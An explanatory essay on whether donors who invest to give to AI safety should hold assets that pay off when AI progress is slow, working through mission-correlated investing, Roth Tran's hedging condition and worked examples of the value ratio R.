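# Mission leveraging in AI safety portfolios: should donors hold assets that pay off when AI progress is slow?

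## What does it mean to hedge or to leverage a charitable mission?

Mission leveraging means investing money intended for later donation in assets that pay best if the world goes well, in the belief that donations will also do the most good then. Mission hedging, the better-known strategy, means holding assets that pay when things go badly, in the belief that donations do the most good in bad times. Both strategies matter to people who fund AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, because nobody knows how soon such systems will arrive, and the timing may change how much a donation can achieve.

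Both strategies are for donors who are *investing to give*, which means investing money now in order to donate it later. Founders Pledge's *Investing to Give* cites Benjamin Franklin as an early example. Money that he set aside for two American cities grew until 1990, when Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their profits to charity, later launched a Patient Philanthropy Fund on the same principle. Its *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* lists compound interest among the reasons for waiting.

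For a donor to AI safety, the main thing that can change during the wait is the state of AI. *Timelines* are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In a *fast-progress world* it arrives much sooner than the middle of today's forecasts, and in a *slow-progress world* much later. *Impact per dollar* is how much good one more donated dollar does in a given future, and it may differ between the two worlds. The *value ratio*, R, is impact per safety dollar in a fast-progress world divided by impact per safety dollar in a slow-progress world. An R of 3 means a dollar does three times as much good when progress is fast, and an R of 1/3 means it does three times as much when progress is slow. Donors have only rough guesses of R.

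The good that a donor does is the money available on the day of giving multiplied by the impact per dollar on that day. Write W for the money and I for the impact per dollar. Both are uncertain now, and the average of their product is

$$E[W \cdot I] = E[W] \cdot E[I] + \mathrm{Cov}(W, I).$$

The first term is what most people have in mind when they say a donor should earn as much as possible and then give to the best charity. The second term, the covariance, is positive if W and I tend to be above their averages in the same futures. So of two assets with the same average return, the one that pays off when a dollar does more good will do more good on average. The forum post *When to diversify?* treats the covariance as an extra return on the investment, a "mission-correlated return", and estimates that it could exceed 1 percent a year for some assets. The covariance can also be negative.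 The post's example is a risky company in which like-minded donors already hold much of their wealth. When it booms, they all become rich at once, and the next dollar does less good.

### From oil stocks to good and bad worlds

The term "mission hedging" comes from the economist Brigitte Roth Tran. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2015) proved under certain assumptions that a foundation should hold extra shares in the firms it opposes, such as tobacco companies in the case of a lung-cancer charity. Hillebrandt (2018) extended the idea to a wide range of causes in *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*, which gives the example of a climate foundation that buys fossil fuel stocks. The stocks do well if the world burns a lot of oil, so the foundation has more money when there is more to fix and less when there is less.

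Hillebrandt illustrates this with a toy model. A foundation has $1 million, and the planet will warm by either 1 degree or 4 degrees, with equal odds. A diversified portfolio earns $50,000 either way. Oil stocks earn $10,000 in the mild world and $60,000 in the hot one, an average of $35,000, which is 30 percent less. But each $1,000 spent on climate work produces 10 quality-adjusted life years (a year of life in full health counts as one) in the mild world and 100 in the hot one. The diversified foundation therefore gains 500 or 5,000 life years, an average of 2,750. The foundation holding oil stocks gains 100 or 6,000, an average of 3,050, which is 11 percent more.

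The result depends heavily on the tenfold difference in impact per dollar, which Hillebrandt assumed. If the returns stayed the same but the difference were less than fourfold, the diversified portfolio would have more impact.

Hillebrandt also saw two ways the plan could fail. First, buying the shares might help the oil company. He thought this effect negligible on a large stock market, where another investor would have bought the same shares, but much more serious for investments such as seed funding for a startup. Second, impact per dollar might rise with the oil price and then drop, because past some point it is too late to do anything about the climate. The foundation would then have the most money when it could no longer use it well. This second worry is close to the case for mission leveraging in AI, where a donor may fear that very fast progress leaves no time to spend money well.

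In the climate example, the hot world is both the worse one and the one where a dollar does more good. Jonathan Harris of the Total Portfolio Project, a group that studies investing for altruists, distinguished these two facts in *Mission correlation, more than just hedging*, crediting the AI researcher Neel Nanda with the observation that prompted it. Harris uses the term *mission-correlated investing* for holding assets that pay more in the futures where impact per dollar is higher. Harris (2021), in *A Framework for Investing with Altruism*, counts the gain from this as one component of an altruist's total return, alongside the ordinary financial one. The expected gain comes entirely from the match between returns and impact per dollar, regardless of whether the world is in a good or a bad state.

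Mission-correlated investing also changes the spread of outcomes, and the direction depends on whether money does the most good in bad worlds or good ones. Harris counts an outcome as the good the world would have without the donor plus the donor's contribution. If money does the most good in bad worlds, the strategy makes those worlds a lot better and good worlds slightly worse. This narrows the spread and is called *mission hedging*. If money does the most good in good worlds, the strategy makes those worlds a lot better and bad worlds slightly worse. This raises both the average and the spread and is called *mission leveraging*. Harris calls hedging a "win-win" and leveraging just a "win".

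Hedging reduces the spread in the total outcome. Hillebrandt's oil-holding foundation itself does either 100 or 6,000 life years of good, a wider range than the diversified foundation's 500 to 5,000. It hedges only in the sense that it does the most good when the planet is worst off.

Harris then asked whether money does more good in good worlds or in bad ones, and whether the asset pays off when money does more good or when it does less. The table below combines the answers, using Harris's examples. Half of the examples concern a donor to animal welfare, for whom the bad world is one where people eat a lot of meat.

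| | Asset pays when a dollar does more good: hold more of it | Asset pays when a dollar does less good: hold less of it |
|---|---|---|
| **A dollar does more good in the bad world (mission hedging)** | Meat producers; AI companies, for a donor who fears fast progress | Makers of meat alternatives; emerging-market shares, for a global health donor |
| **A dollar does more good in the good world (mission leveraging)** | Makers of meat alternatives; mental health app companies, for a donor who would pay to bring such apps to low-income households | Meat producers; AI companies, for a patient philanthropy fund |

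The animal welfare donor appears in both rows because, even with the same facts about the stocks, the right answer depends on where the donor believes a dollar of charity does more good. Campaigns against meat may get harder once most people have already switched, so that a dollar does more where meat is still popular. A donor who believes this hedges by buying meat companies, which Harris calls investing in "evil", though the label isn't meant as an insult to real firms. Alternatively, early success for meat alternatives in rich countries may prove that the business works, so that a dollar spent promoting them elsewhere then does more. A donor who believes this leverages by buying the alternatives and selling the meat companies.

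The last entry in the table is the first leveraging example that involves AI. Harris suggests that money in a patient philanthropy fund is arguably a bet that impact per dollar will be higher under long timelines, since such a fund is most useful when the best time to spend is far away and the money has had time to grow. A fund like that may want to invest less in AI companies than the market does. The suggestion is tentative, and the reasoning is a bit thin. A longer wait gives the fund more money, but it doesn't necessarily make each dollar do more good, which is what mission-correlated investing requires.

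### Fast and slow AI progress

Most people who worry about AI risk think fast progress is worse than slow progress, because it leaves less time to make the systems safe. Suppose a donor agrees, thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and can choose among three portfolios. An even portfolio pays $1 million in both worlds. An AI tilt, with extra AI stocks, pays $1.5 million if progress is fast and $0.5 million if it is slow. A slow tilt pays $0.5 million if progress is fast and $1.5 million if it is slow. Each pays $1 million on average, so none is a better investment in the ordinary sense. In other words, the *market-implied odds*, the odds of fast against slow progress at which current asset prices would be fair, are also even, so the donor agrees with the market.

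Now suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good in the fast world and 3 in the slow one, so that R is 1/3. The even portfolio does 1 million units of good if progress is fast and 3 million if it is slow, an average of 2 million. The AI tilt does 1.5 million in either world. The slow tilt does 0.5 million if progress is fast and 4.5 million if it is slow, an average of 2.5 million. If the impact figures are reversed, so that R is 3, the AI tilt averages 2.5 million and the slow tilt does 1.5 million in either world.

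| Portfolio | Money if fast | Money if slow | Expected good, R = 1/3 | Expected good, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | $1.0m | $1.0m | 2.0m units | 2.0m units |
| AI tilt | $1.5m | $0.5m | 1.5m units | 2.5m units |
| Slow tilt | $0.5m | $1.5m | 2.5m units | 1.5m units |

If R were exactly 1, all three portfolios would do the same expected good and the donor could stop thinking about AI when investing.

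Suppose also that the slow world is better than the fast one by 10 million units, whatever the donor does. If R = 1/3, the slow world ends up 12 million units ahead with the even portfolio, 10 million with the AI tilt and 14 million with the slow tilt. If R = 3, the gaps are 8, 6 and 10 million respectively. In both cases the AI tilt narrows the gap because it moves money into the worse world, and the slow tilt widens it. Which tilt raises the average depends on R. So the AI tilt is mission hedging at R = 3, and the slow tilt is mission leveraging at R = 1/3. A donor who believes that R is 1/3 and buys AI stocks anyway gets a kind of insurance for the world, but gives up half a million units of expected good.

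The usual advice to AI safety donors assumes that R is above 1. *When to diversify?* considers a donor who expects impact per dollar to rise with rapid progress, and finds it plausible that such a donor would put 20 percent of a portfolio into AI stocks. Michael Dickens, who has written several essays on investing for altruists, raised the opposite possibility in an aside in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*. He noted that if faster progress lowers the chance of finishing enough safety research in time, it might also lower the value of more research, in which case the donor should "mission leverage, not mission hedge".

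Whether AI stocks are a hedge depends on whether the donor thinks fast AI progress is bad. Some donors think it is good, perhaps because they expect AI to cure diseases sooner. If such a donor also thinks that a dollar does more good when progress is fast, then holding AI stocks is mission leveraging, since the stocks pay off when the world is already going well. The arithmetic in the table is the same for this donor as for one who is hedging. *When to diversify?* gives the similar example of a space enthusiast who funds work on space governance and invests in SpaceX.

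### Two other kinds of leverage

In finance, "leverage" means borrowing to invest. A donor with $1 million who borrows another $1 million and puts it all in a stock fund gains about 20 percent, less the interest on the loan, when the fund rises by 10 percent, and loses about 20 percent, plus the interest, when it falls by 10. Borrowing magnifies a portfolio's gains and losses, but if the portfolio pays the same in fast and slow worlds, borrowing doesn't move money from one to the other. The slow tilt in the example does, without a loan. A donor could combine the two by borrowing to buy assets that pay when progress is slow, but each is a separate decision with its own risks. The word "leverage" can mislead because writers on this subject use it for both borrowing and mission leveraging. *Asset Allocation and Leverage for Altruists with Constraints* uses it to mean borrowing, while Dickens's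 essay on AI progress uses both senses within a few pages.

Charity workers use "leverage" in a third sense. They say that a grant has leverage if a small sum moves a large one, or if it sways a government's decision. This kind of influence is one of the things that determine impact per dollar, but it is not a way of investing. A donor might well think that safety grants have more influence in a slow-progress world, which would be a reason to believe that R is below 1.

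### What the $1 million example leaves out

The example assumes that the AI tilt pays off when progress is fast, which may not be true. The forum question *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good) suggests that donations are probably most needed in worlds where advanced AI goes badly, and that AI shares may crash in those same worlds. It also mentions, but doubts, the reply that AI shares are most likely to fall because the technology disappoints, in which case they do track the speed of progress. A stock price may follow the speed of progress, its safety, or neither. *When to diversify?* assumes a correlation of only 30 percent between AI stocks and the impact per dollar of its AI donor, whereas the example assumes a perfect match.

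The example also assumes that every dollar does as much good as the one before it. Real charities fund their best projects first, so extra money does less and less. *Relative risk aversion*, or gamma, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as spending grows. At gamma = 0 it doesn't fall, as in the example, and a donor who believes that R is 1/3 should tilt toward slow progress as far as the market allows. At gamma = 1 returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. When gamma is above zero, tilting toward the slow world makes the next dollar there less valuable, so at some point the donor should stop. Dickens complains in *A Preliminary Model of Mission-Correlated Investing* that Roth Tran's result shows only that a donor should hold more than zero of the assets in question, which could mean 1 percent or 100 percent.

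## When does the best portfolio switch from hedging to leveraging?

In Roth Tran's theorem, the switch depends on whether an extra dollar becomes more or less valuable as the problem gets worse. The model has a foundation that wants to reduce some bad activity, such as smoking. The foundation first divides its endowment among assets. Then a shock changes both the amount of smoking and the value of the assets. The foundation sees the result, spends everything on fighting smoking, and cares only about how much smoking remains. In the basic version, buying a tobacco company's shares does not help the company.

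Roth Tran asks what the foundation gains by moving a little money from asset k to asset j:

$$\frac{dE[U]}{d\alpha_j} = a_0\,\mathrm{Cov}(U_A,\; r_j - r_k) + a_0\,E[U_A]\,E[r_j - r_k].$$

Here U is the foundation's utility, α_j is the share of the endowment in asset j, a_0 is the starting endowment, and r_j and r_k are the returns on assets j and k. U_A is the marginal utility of money, the value of one more dollar on the day the foundation spends it. The second term is the difference in expected returns. The first term is positive if asset j pays more than asset k in the futures where an extra dollar is worth more.

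Roth Tran splits the covariance into a part from the whole stock market and a part from the single firm. The market part matters to a charity that trains the unemployed, which needs money most in a recession and so may want assets that don't fall with the market. The firm part matters to the lung-cancer charity, which wants exposure to the ups and downs of one tobacco company because they follow the number of smokers, while an ordinary investor diversifies them away.

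### The condition and its reverse

Tobacco shares therefore belong in the portfolio if a dollar does more for the foundation when more people smoke. Roth Tran writes this condition as U_AB > 0, where A stands for assets and B for the bad activity. Two things can make it true, and the chain rule separates them:

$$U_{AB} = U''\,y_a\,y_b + U'\,y_{ab}.$$

The function y is the amount of bad activity left after the foundation has spent its money, and its subscripts show how y changes with assets and with the starting level of bad activity.

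The first term is about damage. It is positive if each further unit of the bad activity hurts more than the one before. Roth Tran's example is habitat loss, where the first hectares cost a species little and the last ones cost it everything. (The working paper prints the curvature of U with the opposite sign. That looks like a slip, since the verbal argument needs damage that grows.)

The second term, which is about technology, is positive if a dollar removes more of the bad activity when there is more of it. For example, if an advertising campaign persuades 2 percent of smokers to quit, the same spending produces 20,000 quitters in a country with 1 million smokers and 40,000 in a country with 2 million.

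If neither effect is present, U_AB is zero and the foundation has no reason to look beyond ordinary returns. If U_AB is negative, the covariance changes sign, and the foundation should hold less of the firms it opposes than an ordinary investor would, and more of whatever pays when the problem shrinks. Disease control is a plausible example. A small team of contact tracers may stop an outbreak of 50 cases but makes little difference to one of 50,000, so a donor who funds such teams would rather have the money while outbreaks are small.

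In general, a donor should hedge if the marginal value of money rises as the bad thing grows, and leverage if that value falls. For a donor who regards fast AI progress as the bad thing, U_AB > 0 is equivalent to R > 1.

Even when the condition holds, other considerations can outweigh it. Roth Tran's fuller model includes three: supporters may stop donating, the investment may help the firm, and the foundation's managers may hate owning it. The evidence suggests that the first two are often small. In 2011, 64 percent of American private foundations received no donations. In one calibrated model of pollution, green investors would need to account for at least 20 percent of the investment in a polluting firm before it cleaned up. All three drawbacks come from owning objectionable companies, so they affect a hedging donor who buys AI shares but mostly don't affect a leveraging donor who holds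 uncontroversial assets with no link to AI.

### How far to tilt

The theorem gives the direction of a small move away from an ordinary portfolio. Getting an amount takes more assumptions, and the simplest set has two worlds and a fixed gamma. Let p be the chance of fast progress, and let the donor end up with W_f dollars in the fast world and W_s in the slow one. A donor who agrees with the market-implied odds can choose any pair of amounts with the same average as the starting wealth W_0:

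$$p\,W_f + (1-p)\,W_s = W_0.$$

The donor wants to maximise

$$p\,R\,u(W_f) + (1-p)\,u(W_s), \qquad u'(W) = W^{-\gamma}.$$

The function u captures diminishing returns, and R compares the two worlds at equal spending. At the best split, the donor can't gain by shifting a little more money either way. A dollar given up in the slow world buys (1−p)/p dollars in the fast one, so the probabilities cancel, which leaves

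$$R\,W_f^{-\gamma} = W_s^{-\gamma} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{W_f}{W_s} = R^{1/\gamma}.$$

With even odds, $1 million and gamma = 1, the best split at R = 3 is $1.5 million if progress is fast and $0.5 million if it is slow, which is the AI tilt from the earlier example. At R = 1/3 the two amounts swap, which gives the slow tilt. With gamma = 2 the donor tilts less because the value of extra money falls faster, and the best split at R = 3 is about $1.27 million if progress is fast and $0.73 million if it is slow.

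At R = 1 the two amounts are equal for any gamma. Gamma therefore affects only the size of the tilt, and the best portfolio switches from hedging to leveraging when R falls below 1.

The probability p has also dropped out. A donor who is 90 percent sure of fast progress should choose the same ratio as one who is 10 percent sure, provided that each agrees with the market. Dickens lists the expected rate of AI progress in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* among the things that seem to matter for hedging and don't. (A donor who disagrees with the market has a separate reason to trade.)

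The rule works best if W stands for the money of everyone who funds the same work. A small donor barely changes how much AI safety research gets done, so gamma is close to zero for that donor's own money. Dickens quotes a similar comment by Linch Zhang, who aims to maximise the logarithm of the effective altruism movement's total wealth and so treats his own contribution as roughly linear. If the movement as a whole holds too little of some asset, a small donor who thinks this way could reasonably put all their giving money into it, but a billionaire who supplies much of the funding could not.

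### Where R comes from

R has to be derived from a belief about how research turns into safety, and different beliefs that seem plausible at first put R on different sides of 1. Dickens considers several, but writes that he "basically made up these utility functions without any strong justification".

His main version makes the marginal value of money proportional to the speed of AI progress, so R is the ratio of the two speeds and always exceeds 1. He defends it by picturing research as drawing ideas from an urn, where any idea might be the one that makes AI safe and researchers draw the most promising ones first. If progress is fast, they draw few ideas, and the last is still fairly promising. If progress is slow, they draw many, and an idea that a donor pays for today would probably have been found later by somebody else.

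This amounts to assuming that the chance of success grows with the logarithm of total research. If the slow world has three times as much research, each extra unit in that world is worth a third as much, and R is 3. Dickens notes that a small urn would weaken the effect, and he thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the proportional assumption makes hedging look better than it is.

A second version assumes that safety requires a fixed but unknown amount of research. Things go well if researchers complete it before transformative AI arrives, and badly otherwise. An extra unit of research then matters only if it brings the total up to the required amount.

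Suppose the amount of research required is equally likely to be anything between 50 and 150 units, and the slow world gets three times as much research as the fast one. If the fast world gets 30 units and the slow world gets 90, an extra unit adds nothing in the fast world and 1 percentage point to the chance of success in the slow one, so R is 0. If the field is three times larger, the fast world gets 90 units and the slow world gets 270. An extra unit then adds 1 percentage point in the fast world and nothing in the slow one, where the work is already done, so R is infinite.

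Dickens had this finish-line version in mind when he raised the possibility of leveraging. He set it aside partly because its answers change so much with the forecasts, and partly because most people believe that marginal research is worth more when less of it gets done. The first reason is a fair complaint about the model, but it doesn't show that the right answer is any less sensitive in reality. The second reason fits a field in which many partial results each help a little, but it fits less well if only a complete solution counts and the field is far from having one.

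Dickens's third version, "compound-until-AGI", lets the donor's money grow until transformative AI arrives. Each additional dollar then adds less to the chance of solving the problem. He found that this function "heavily disfavors mission hedging" compared with ordinary investing, and he thought it might be the more accurate one. That result doesn't necessarily mean the function favours leveraging.

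Suppose a donor learns early which world has come about, and one more dollar is in hand. It will grow by a factor G before the day of spending. The rest of the donor's money will grow by G as well, which lowers the value of each dollar. With constant gamma the extra dollar is worth

$$G \cdot (G\,W)^{-\gamma} = G^{\,1-\gamma}\,W^{-\gamma}.$$

At gamma = 1 the two effects cancel and R is 1. If money grows at 5 percent a year, with 5 years to go in the fast world and 25 in the slow one, G is about 2.65 times larger in the slow world. If gamma is 2, R is then about 2.65 and the donor should hedge. If gamma is 0.5, R is about 0.61 and the donor should leverage.

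Dickens considered only values of gamma above 1, reasoning that the probability of a good outcome has a ceiling, so the value of money must have one too. This restriction is why his best long-run portfolio under this function still contains some of the hedge. He mentions that gamma could be below 1 but doesn't pursue that case, which is the one where compounding would favour leveraging.

### An S-shaped chance of success

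Between steady diminishing returns and a hard finish line lies a curve shaped like an S. When the chance of success is close to zero, a little more effort barely moves it. Near 50 percent the same effort moves it a lot, and near certainty it again moves it little. A convenient form sets the odds of success by comparing total safety effort E with the difficulty of the problem D:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{E}{D}\right)^{k}.$$

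P is the baseline chance of success, before the donor gives anything, and k is the steepness of the curve. A given percentage increase in effort raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to P(1−P). With k = 1, a 1 percent increase in effort adds 0.25 percentage points if P is 0.50, but only about 0.02 points if P is 0.02.

A dollar, though, is a smaller percentage of a larger effort. Dividing by E gives the value of a dollar, and the ratio between the worlds is

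$$R = \frac{P_f(1-P_f)}{P_s(1-P_s)} \times \frac{E_s}{E_f}.$$

The first factor favours whichever world has a chance of success closer to 50 percent. The second factor is the crowding effect from the urn, which favours the fast world because the slow one has more effort in it. The formula assumes that k and the value of success are the same in both worlds.

It is reasonable to assume that more effort will go into AI safety if AI progress is slow. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a rough research note that compares AI arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045, puts past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, its resources triple in about 5 to 12 years. According to the note, governments and other institutions will probably also spend more on the problem if they have longer to notice it, and the risk of AI takeover is probably lower on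 longer timelines.

The table assumes total safety effort is three times as large in the slow world. The chances of success are illustrative, and neither they nor the resulting values of R come from published estimates.

| Chance of success if fast | Chance of success if slow | P(1−P) fast ÷ P(1−P) slow | R, with three times the effort if slow | Best tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 0.36 | about 1.1 | almost none, slightly toward hedging |
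| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0196 ÷ 0.25 = 0.08 | about 0.24 | leveraging |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 ÷ 0.09 = 2.8 | about 8 | strong hedging |

A donor who thinks safety is very unlikely to succeed if AI comes fast, and has about even odds if it comes slowly, should leverage. A donor who thinks the odds are about even if AI comes fast, and that success is nearly assured if it comes slowly, should hedge heavily. Both donors think fast progress is much more dangerous, but they disagree about how likely success is overall.

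A comment collected in Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, gives the second donor's view some support. The commenter wondered whether a crash in the value of AI companies might be fine despite its effect on safety funding, since money would be worth much less in that world. This is roughly the bottom row of the table, where the slow world is safe enough to need little help.

The first row is very close to the switch. With a 50 percent chance of success in the slow world, R equals 1 when the chance in the fast world is about 9 percent. An estimate of 10 percent therefore favors hedging and 8 percent favors leveraging, though few people could defend choosing one estimate over the other. The tilt near the switch is small, so a mistake there does little harm. If the slow world has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance in the fast world has to drop to about 3 percent before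 leveraging makes sense.

Such a large difference in the chance of success between the worlds also needs an explanation. Going from 10 to 50 percent multiplies the odds of success by 9, which three times as much effort does by itself if k is 2. Going from 2 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by 49. That would need a k of about 3.5 with the same tripling of effort, or else a slow world in which the problem is easier for other reasons. The research note's candidate is a slower takeoff, which would leave people more time to respond and to use weaker AI systems to check stronger ones.

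If k is 1 and the problem is equally hard in both worlds, each extra dollar does less than the one before it, and R is above 1 however unlikely success looks in the fast world. So pessimism about fast progress doesn't justify leveraging unless the donor also believes either that effort becomes much more effective once there is enough of it, or that slow progress makes the problem easier.

The steep version, with k above 1, complicates the tilt for very large funders. The bottom of the curve bends upward, so in a nearly hopeless world the second billion dollars does more than the first. R measures only the effect of one extra dollar on top of existing effort, so a funder who could multiply the fast world's effort several times over would have to compare whole plans. That funder could find that a huge push in the fast world beats a modest addition in the slow one. The two-state rule doesn't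 apply in this case because it assumes diminishing returns in both worlds.

### Does leveraging abandon the worst worlds?

Some donors will accept all of this and still dislike the conclusion, because if fast progress is more dangerous, leveraging leaves them with less money when the danger is greater.

A donor who leverages usually still has money in the fast world. At R = 0.24, with even odds and gamma = 1, a donor who starts with $1 million has nearly $0.4 million there. With gamma = 2, it's about $0.65 million. Only a donor whose gamma is close to zero would have almost nothing in the fast world.

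The worry is more serious if the donor is risk-averse about the total amount of good in the world. Gamma covers only risk aversion about spending. A donor who is risk-averse about total good thinks an improvement of the same size matters more when the world is in a bad state. In Roth Tran's formula, this effect belongs to the damage term, while the S-curve's effects belong to the technology term. The two terms can push the best portfolio in opposite directions.

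Suppose a dollar does half as much good in the fast world, so that R is 0.5, but the donor gives three times as much weight to good done there. The donor then behaves as if R were 1.5. At gamma = 1 and even odds, the best $1 million portfolio switches from leveraging, where it pays $0.67 million in the fast world and $1.33 million in the slow world, back to hedging, where it pays $1.2 million in the fast world and $0.8 million in the slow world.

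In general, the extra weight must exceed 1/R to restore hedging, so it must be more than 2 in this case and more than 4 at R = 0.24. A donor who values total good logarithmically would give a threefold weight if the slow world contained three times as much good as the fast one.

People who maximise expected good reply that the extra weight is a mistake. At R = 0.5, each dollar moved from the slow world to the fast one gives up two units of good to gain one. If the units are lives, two people die in one future so that one can live in another, equally likely future, and the only justification is that the second future was worse to begin with. Harris takes a milder view in *Mission correlation, more than just hedging*, where he says the value of a smaller spread relative to the gain in expected good depends on the donor's cause, worldview and approach to uncertainty.

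Both sides of the dispute approve of hedging when R is above 1. The case for leveraging depends more on treating expected good as the right goal.

Philosophers contest that goal. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* covers arguments, dating from the mid-twentieth century, that a person may rationally give more weight to the worst outcomes than expected utility theory allows. Whether a donor should do so on other people's behalf is a separate question. In the comments on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, its author compares attitudes to risk to personal preferences, where there is no correct answer. The author grants that a utilitarian can consistently ignore other people's attitudes to risk, but doubts that this is the right moral view.

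For AI, however, the objection is weaker than it looks, whichever side is right about risk. Suppose only two outcomes matter, success and catastrophe, and each has the same value in the fast world as in the slow one. Then a donor can change only the overall probability of success. Risk-averse and risk-neutral donors both prefer a higher probability, so they choose the same portfolio. The fast world is worse only because success is less likely there, and that is already included in R. Giving the fast world three times the weight would mean caring more about a percentage point of success because the starting chance was low, which is different from disliking catastrophe.

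If success is worth less when AI progress is fast, donors may again have reason to put extra weight on assets that pay off when progress is slow. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* offers two sets of guesses, which imply that a future without AI takeover is worth about 30 to 50 percent more if AI research is fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power is more likely in the earlier case.

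A risk-neutral donor would therefore value success in the slow world at up to 1.5 times success in the fast one. The most risk-averse donor, who wants only to avoid catastrophe, would value them equally. So if catastrophe is equally bad in both worlds, risk aversion can raise the weight on the fast world by a factor of at most 1.5. That is not enough to bring a donor at R = 0.5 back to hedging, which takes a factor of more than 2.

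## Why might safety money do more good if AI progress is slow?

Most of the reasons people give for a high or low R come from a related debate about whether to prepare for short or long timelines. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) lists the main ones, four for acting on short timelines and five for acting on long ones. Delaney finds it hard to know how they balance out.

Delaney was mostly thinking of people choosing what to work on, and the answer may be different for money. According to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, the January 2026 research note that quantified the comparison, efforts to prevent AI takeover probably do the most good if transformative AI is 2 to 10 years away. Direct work does the most good near the short end of that range, and funding near the long end. A donor who invests to give also spends the money later, after learning something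 about how fast AI is progressing, and this changes the weight of several items on Delaney's list.

### Turning money into researchers

Donations support safety research by paying people, and people take time to train. Delaney writes of *serial dependencies*, steps that must happen one after another, as in some international agreements or a movement that grows by recruiting. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly expects field-building and foundational research to do more good if AI is delayed. Delaney adds that many people in AI safety are still junior, so if progress is slow, the same grant would go to someone with more experience and influence.

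To estimate roughly how much the training delay could matter, suppose the donor's investments pay off 3 years before transformative AI in the fast world and 15 years before it in the slow one. Suppose also that a trainee needs 2 years before doing useful research and costs as much per year as a researcher. Then 3 years of pay buy 1 year of research in the fast world, while 15 years of pay buy 13 years of research in the slow one. A dollar therefore buys 2.6 times as much research in the slow world, and if the worlds were otherwise alike, R would be about 0.38.

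They probably aren't alike. If research follows Dickens's urn model, R goes back up to about 1.15 when the slow world has three times as much research, but is only 0.77 when it has twice as much. So the training delay can cancel the usual reason for hedging, but it doesn't clearly do so. The fast-world donor could also hire people who already know the work, though this mostly moves them from one employer to another.

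Delaney's list has two replies to the argument from training. One is option value: people who prepare for short timelines can change plans if AI turns out to be slow, whereas people who prepared for long timelines can't get the lost years back. That is a good reason to aim today's work, and today's grants, at the fast world. But it is a poor reason to hold savings that pay only if progress is fast. If the field deals with the fast world first and leaves the slow one for later, then the savings are for the slow world. (Delaney makes an exception for plans such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end.)

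The other reply is that people understand the near future better. Someone working on AI that arrives in 2028 can study systems much like the ones that will matter. *Timelines to what?* points out that research aimed at longer timelines has to speculate about a situation that might be quite different from the present. Again, this applies to work done now. A donor who saves until 2036 can choose grants based on the systems that exist then, so the problem mostly doesn't affect saved money.

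There may also be a political reason. Delaney suggests that a donor who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to safety advocates will find policy work more promising on longer timelines, because someone else may be in office by then. This argument depends heavily on who the successor is.

### Buying research from AI systems

The training delay would matter much less if AI systems could do the research. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, senior research fellows at the research organisation Forethought, discuss this prospect in its July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that its abilities improve very quickly. MacAskill and Davidson expect that AI able to replace human workers would remove the hiring bottleneck that makes organisations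 hard to grow. A donor could then pay for large amounts of work on biodefence, information security, or interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

This would help most in a world with a long stretch between the first AI systems that can do useful safety research and the first that could escape human control. Call that stretch the window. Suppose safety funders spend a total of B dollars on AI labour during a window of T months. Suppose also that each month's progress grows with the square root of that month's spending, because a thousand AI workers running at once repeat each other's work. Total progress is then the square root of B times T. One more dollar adds an amount proportional to the square root of T/B, and if a unit of progress is worth the same in both worlds,

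$$R = \sqrt{\frac{B_s/T_s}{B_f/T_f}}.$$

R is below 1 if the fast world has more safety money per month of window. For example, if both worlds have the same budget but the window is 6 months in the fast world and 36 months in the slow one, R is about 0.41. The slow world would need six times the fast world's budget for R to equal 1.

The result depends on the square root, which is a guess. If a thousand workers in one month achieved as much as one worker in a thousand months, the length of the window would make no difference and R would be 1. MacAskill worries about the opposite possibility, that giving money away well depends on slow, real-world learning that no amount of AI labour can speed up. That would undermine his case for waiting but strengthen the case that money does more when there is more time.

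A late arrival doesn't guarantee a long window, however, because AI progress could stall for fifteen years and then jump. The slow world would then have a short window too, and the donor would have gained only the waiting time.

### Playing to one's outs

Delaney argues that someone who thinks an AI disaster is very likely should put effort into worlds with long timelines, because if humanity does survive, timelines were probably long. Delaney links this argument to the S-shaped success curve and compares it to poker, where a losing player plays as though the "outs", the cards that could still win the hand, will come.

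Delaney also gives an opposing argument, called "firefighting". If disaster is unlikely, most of the remaining danger comes from unusually fast progress. The typical disaster might happen in a world where timelines are shorter than in 80 percent of possible scenarios, so anyone who wants to prevent disaster should prepare for that world.

Donors need to know where effort changes the outcome, but both arguments are based on where the good or bad outcomes occur. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the chance of success is 5 percent if AI is fast and 95 percent if it is slow. Then 95 percent of successes happen in slow worlds and 95 percent of disasters in fast ones, so the outs argument favors slow worlds and the firefighting argument favors fast ones. But the success curve is equally flat at 5 and 95 percent, so the comparison would depend on how much effort each world already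 has.

So high risk alone doesn't determine whether safety money does more good when AI progress is fast or slow. A commenter under *Broad Timelines* thinks riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work, but says this is sensitive to their views on risk. The commenter also cites a 25 percent chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years as a reason to focus on short timelines. That probability matters a great deal for someone choosing a project, but it drops out of the two-state rule for an investor who agrees with the market.

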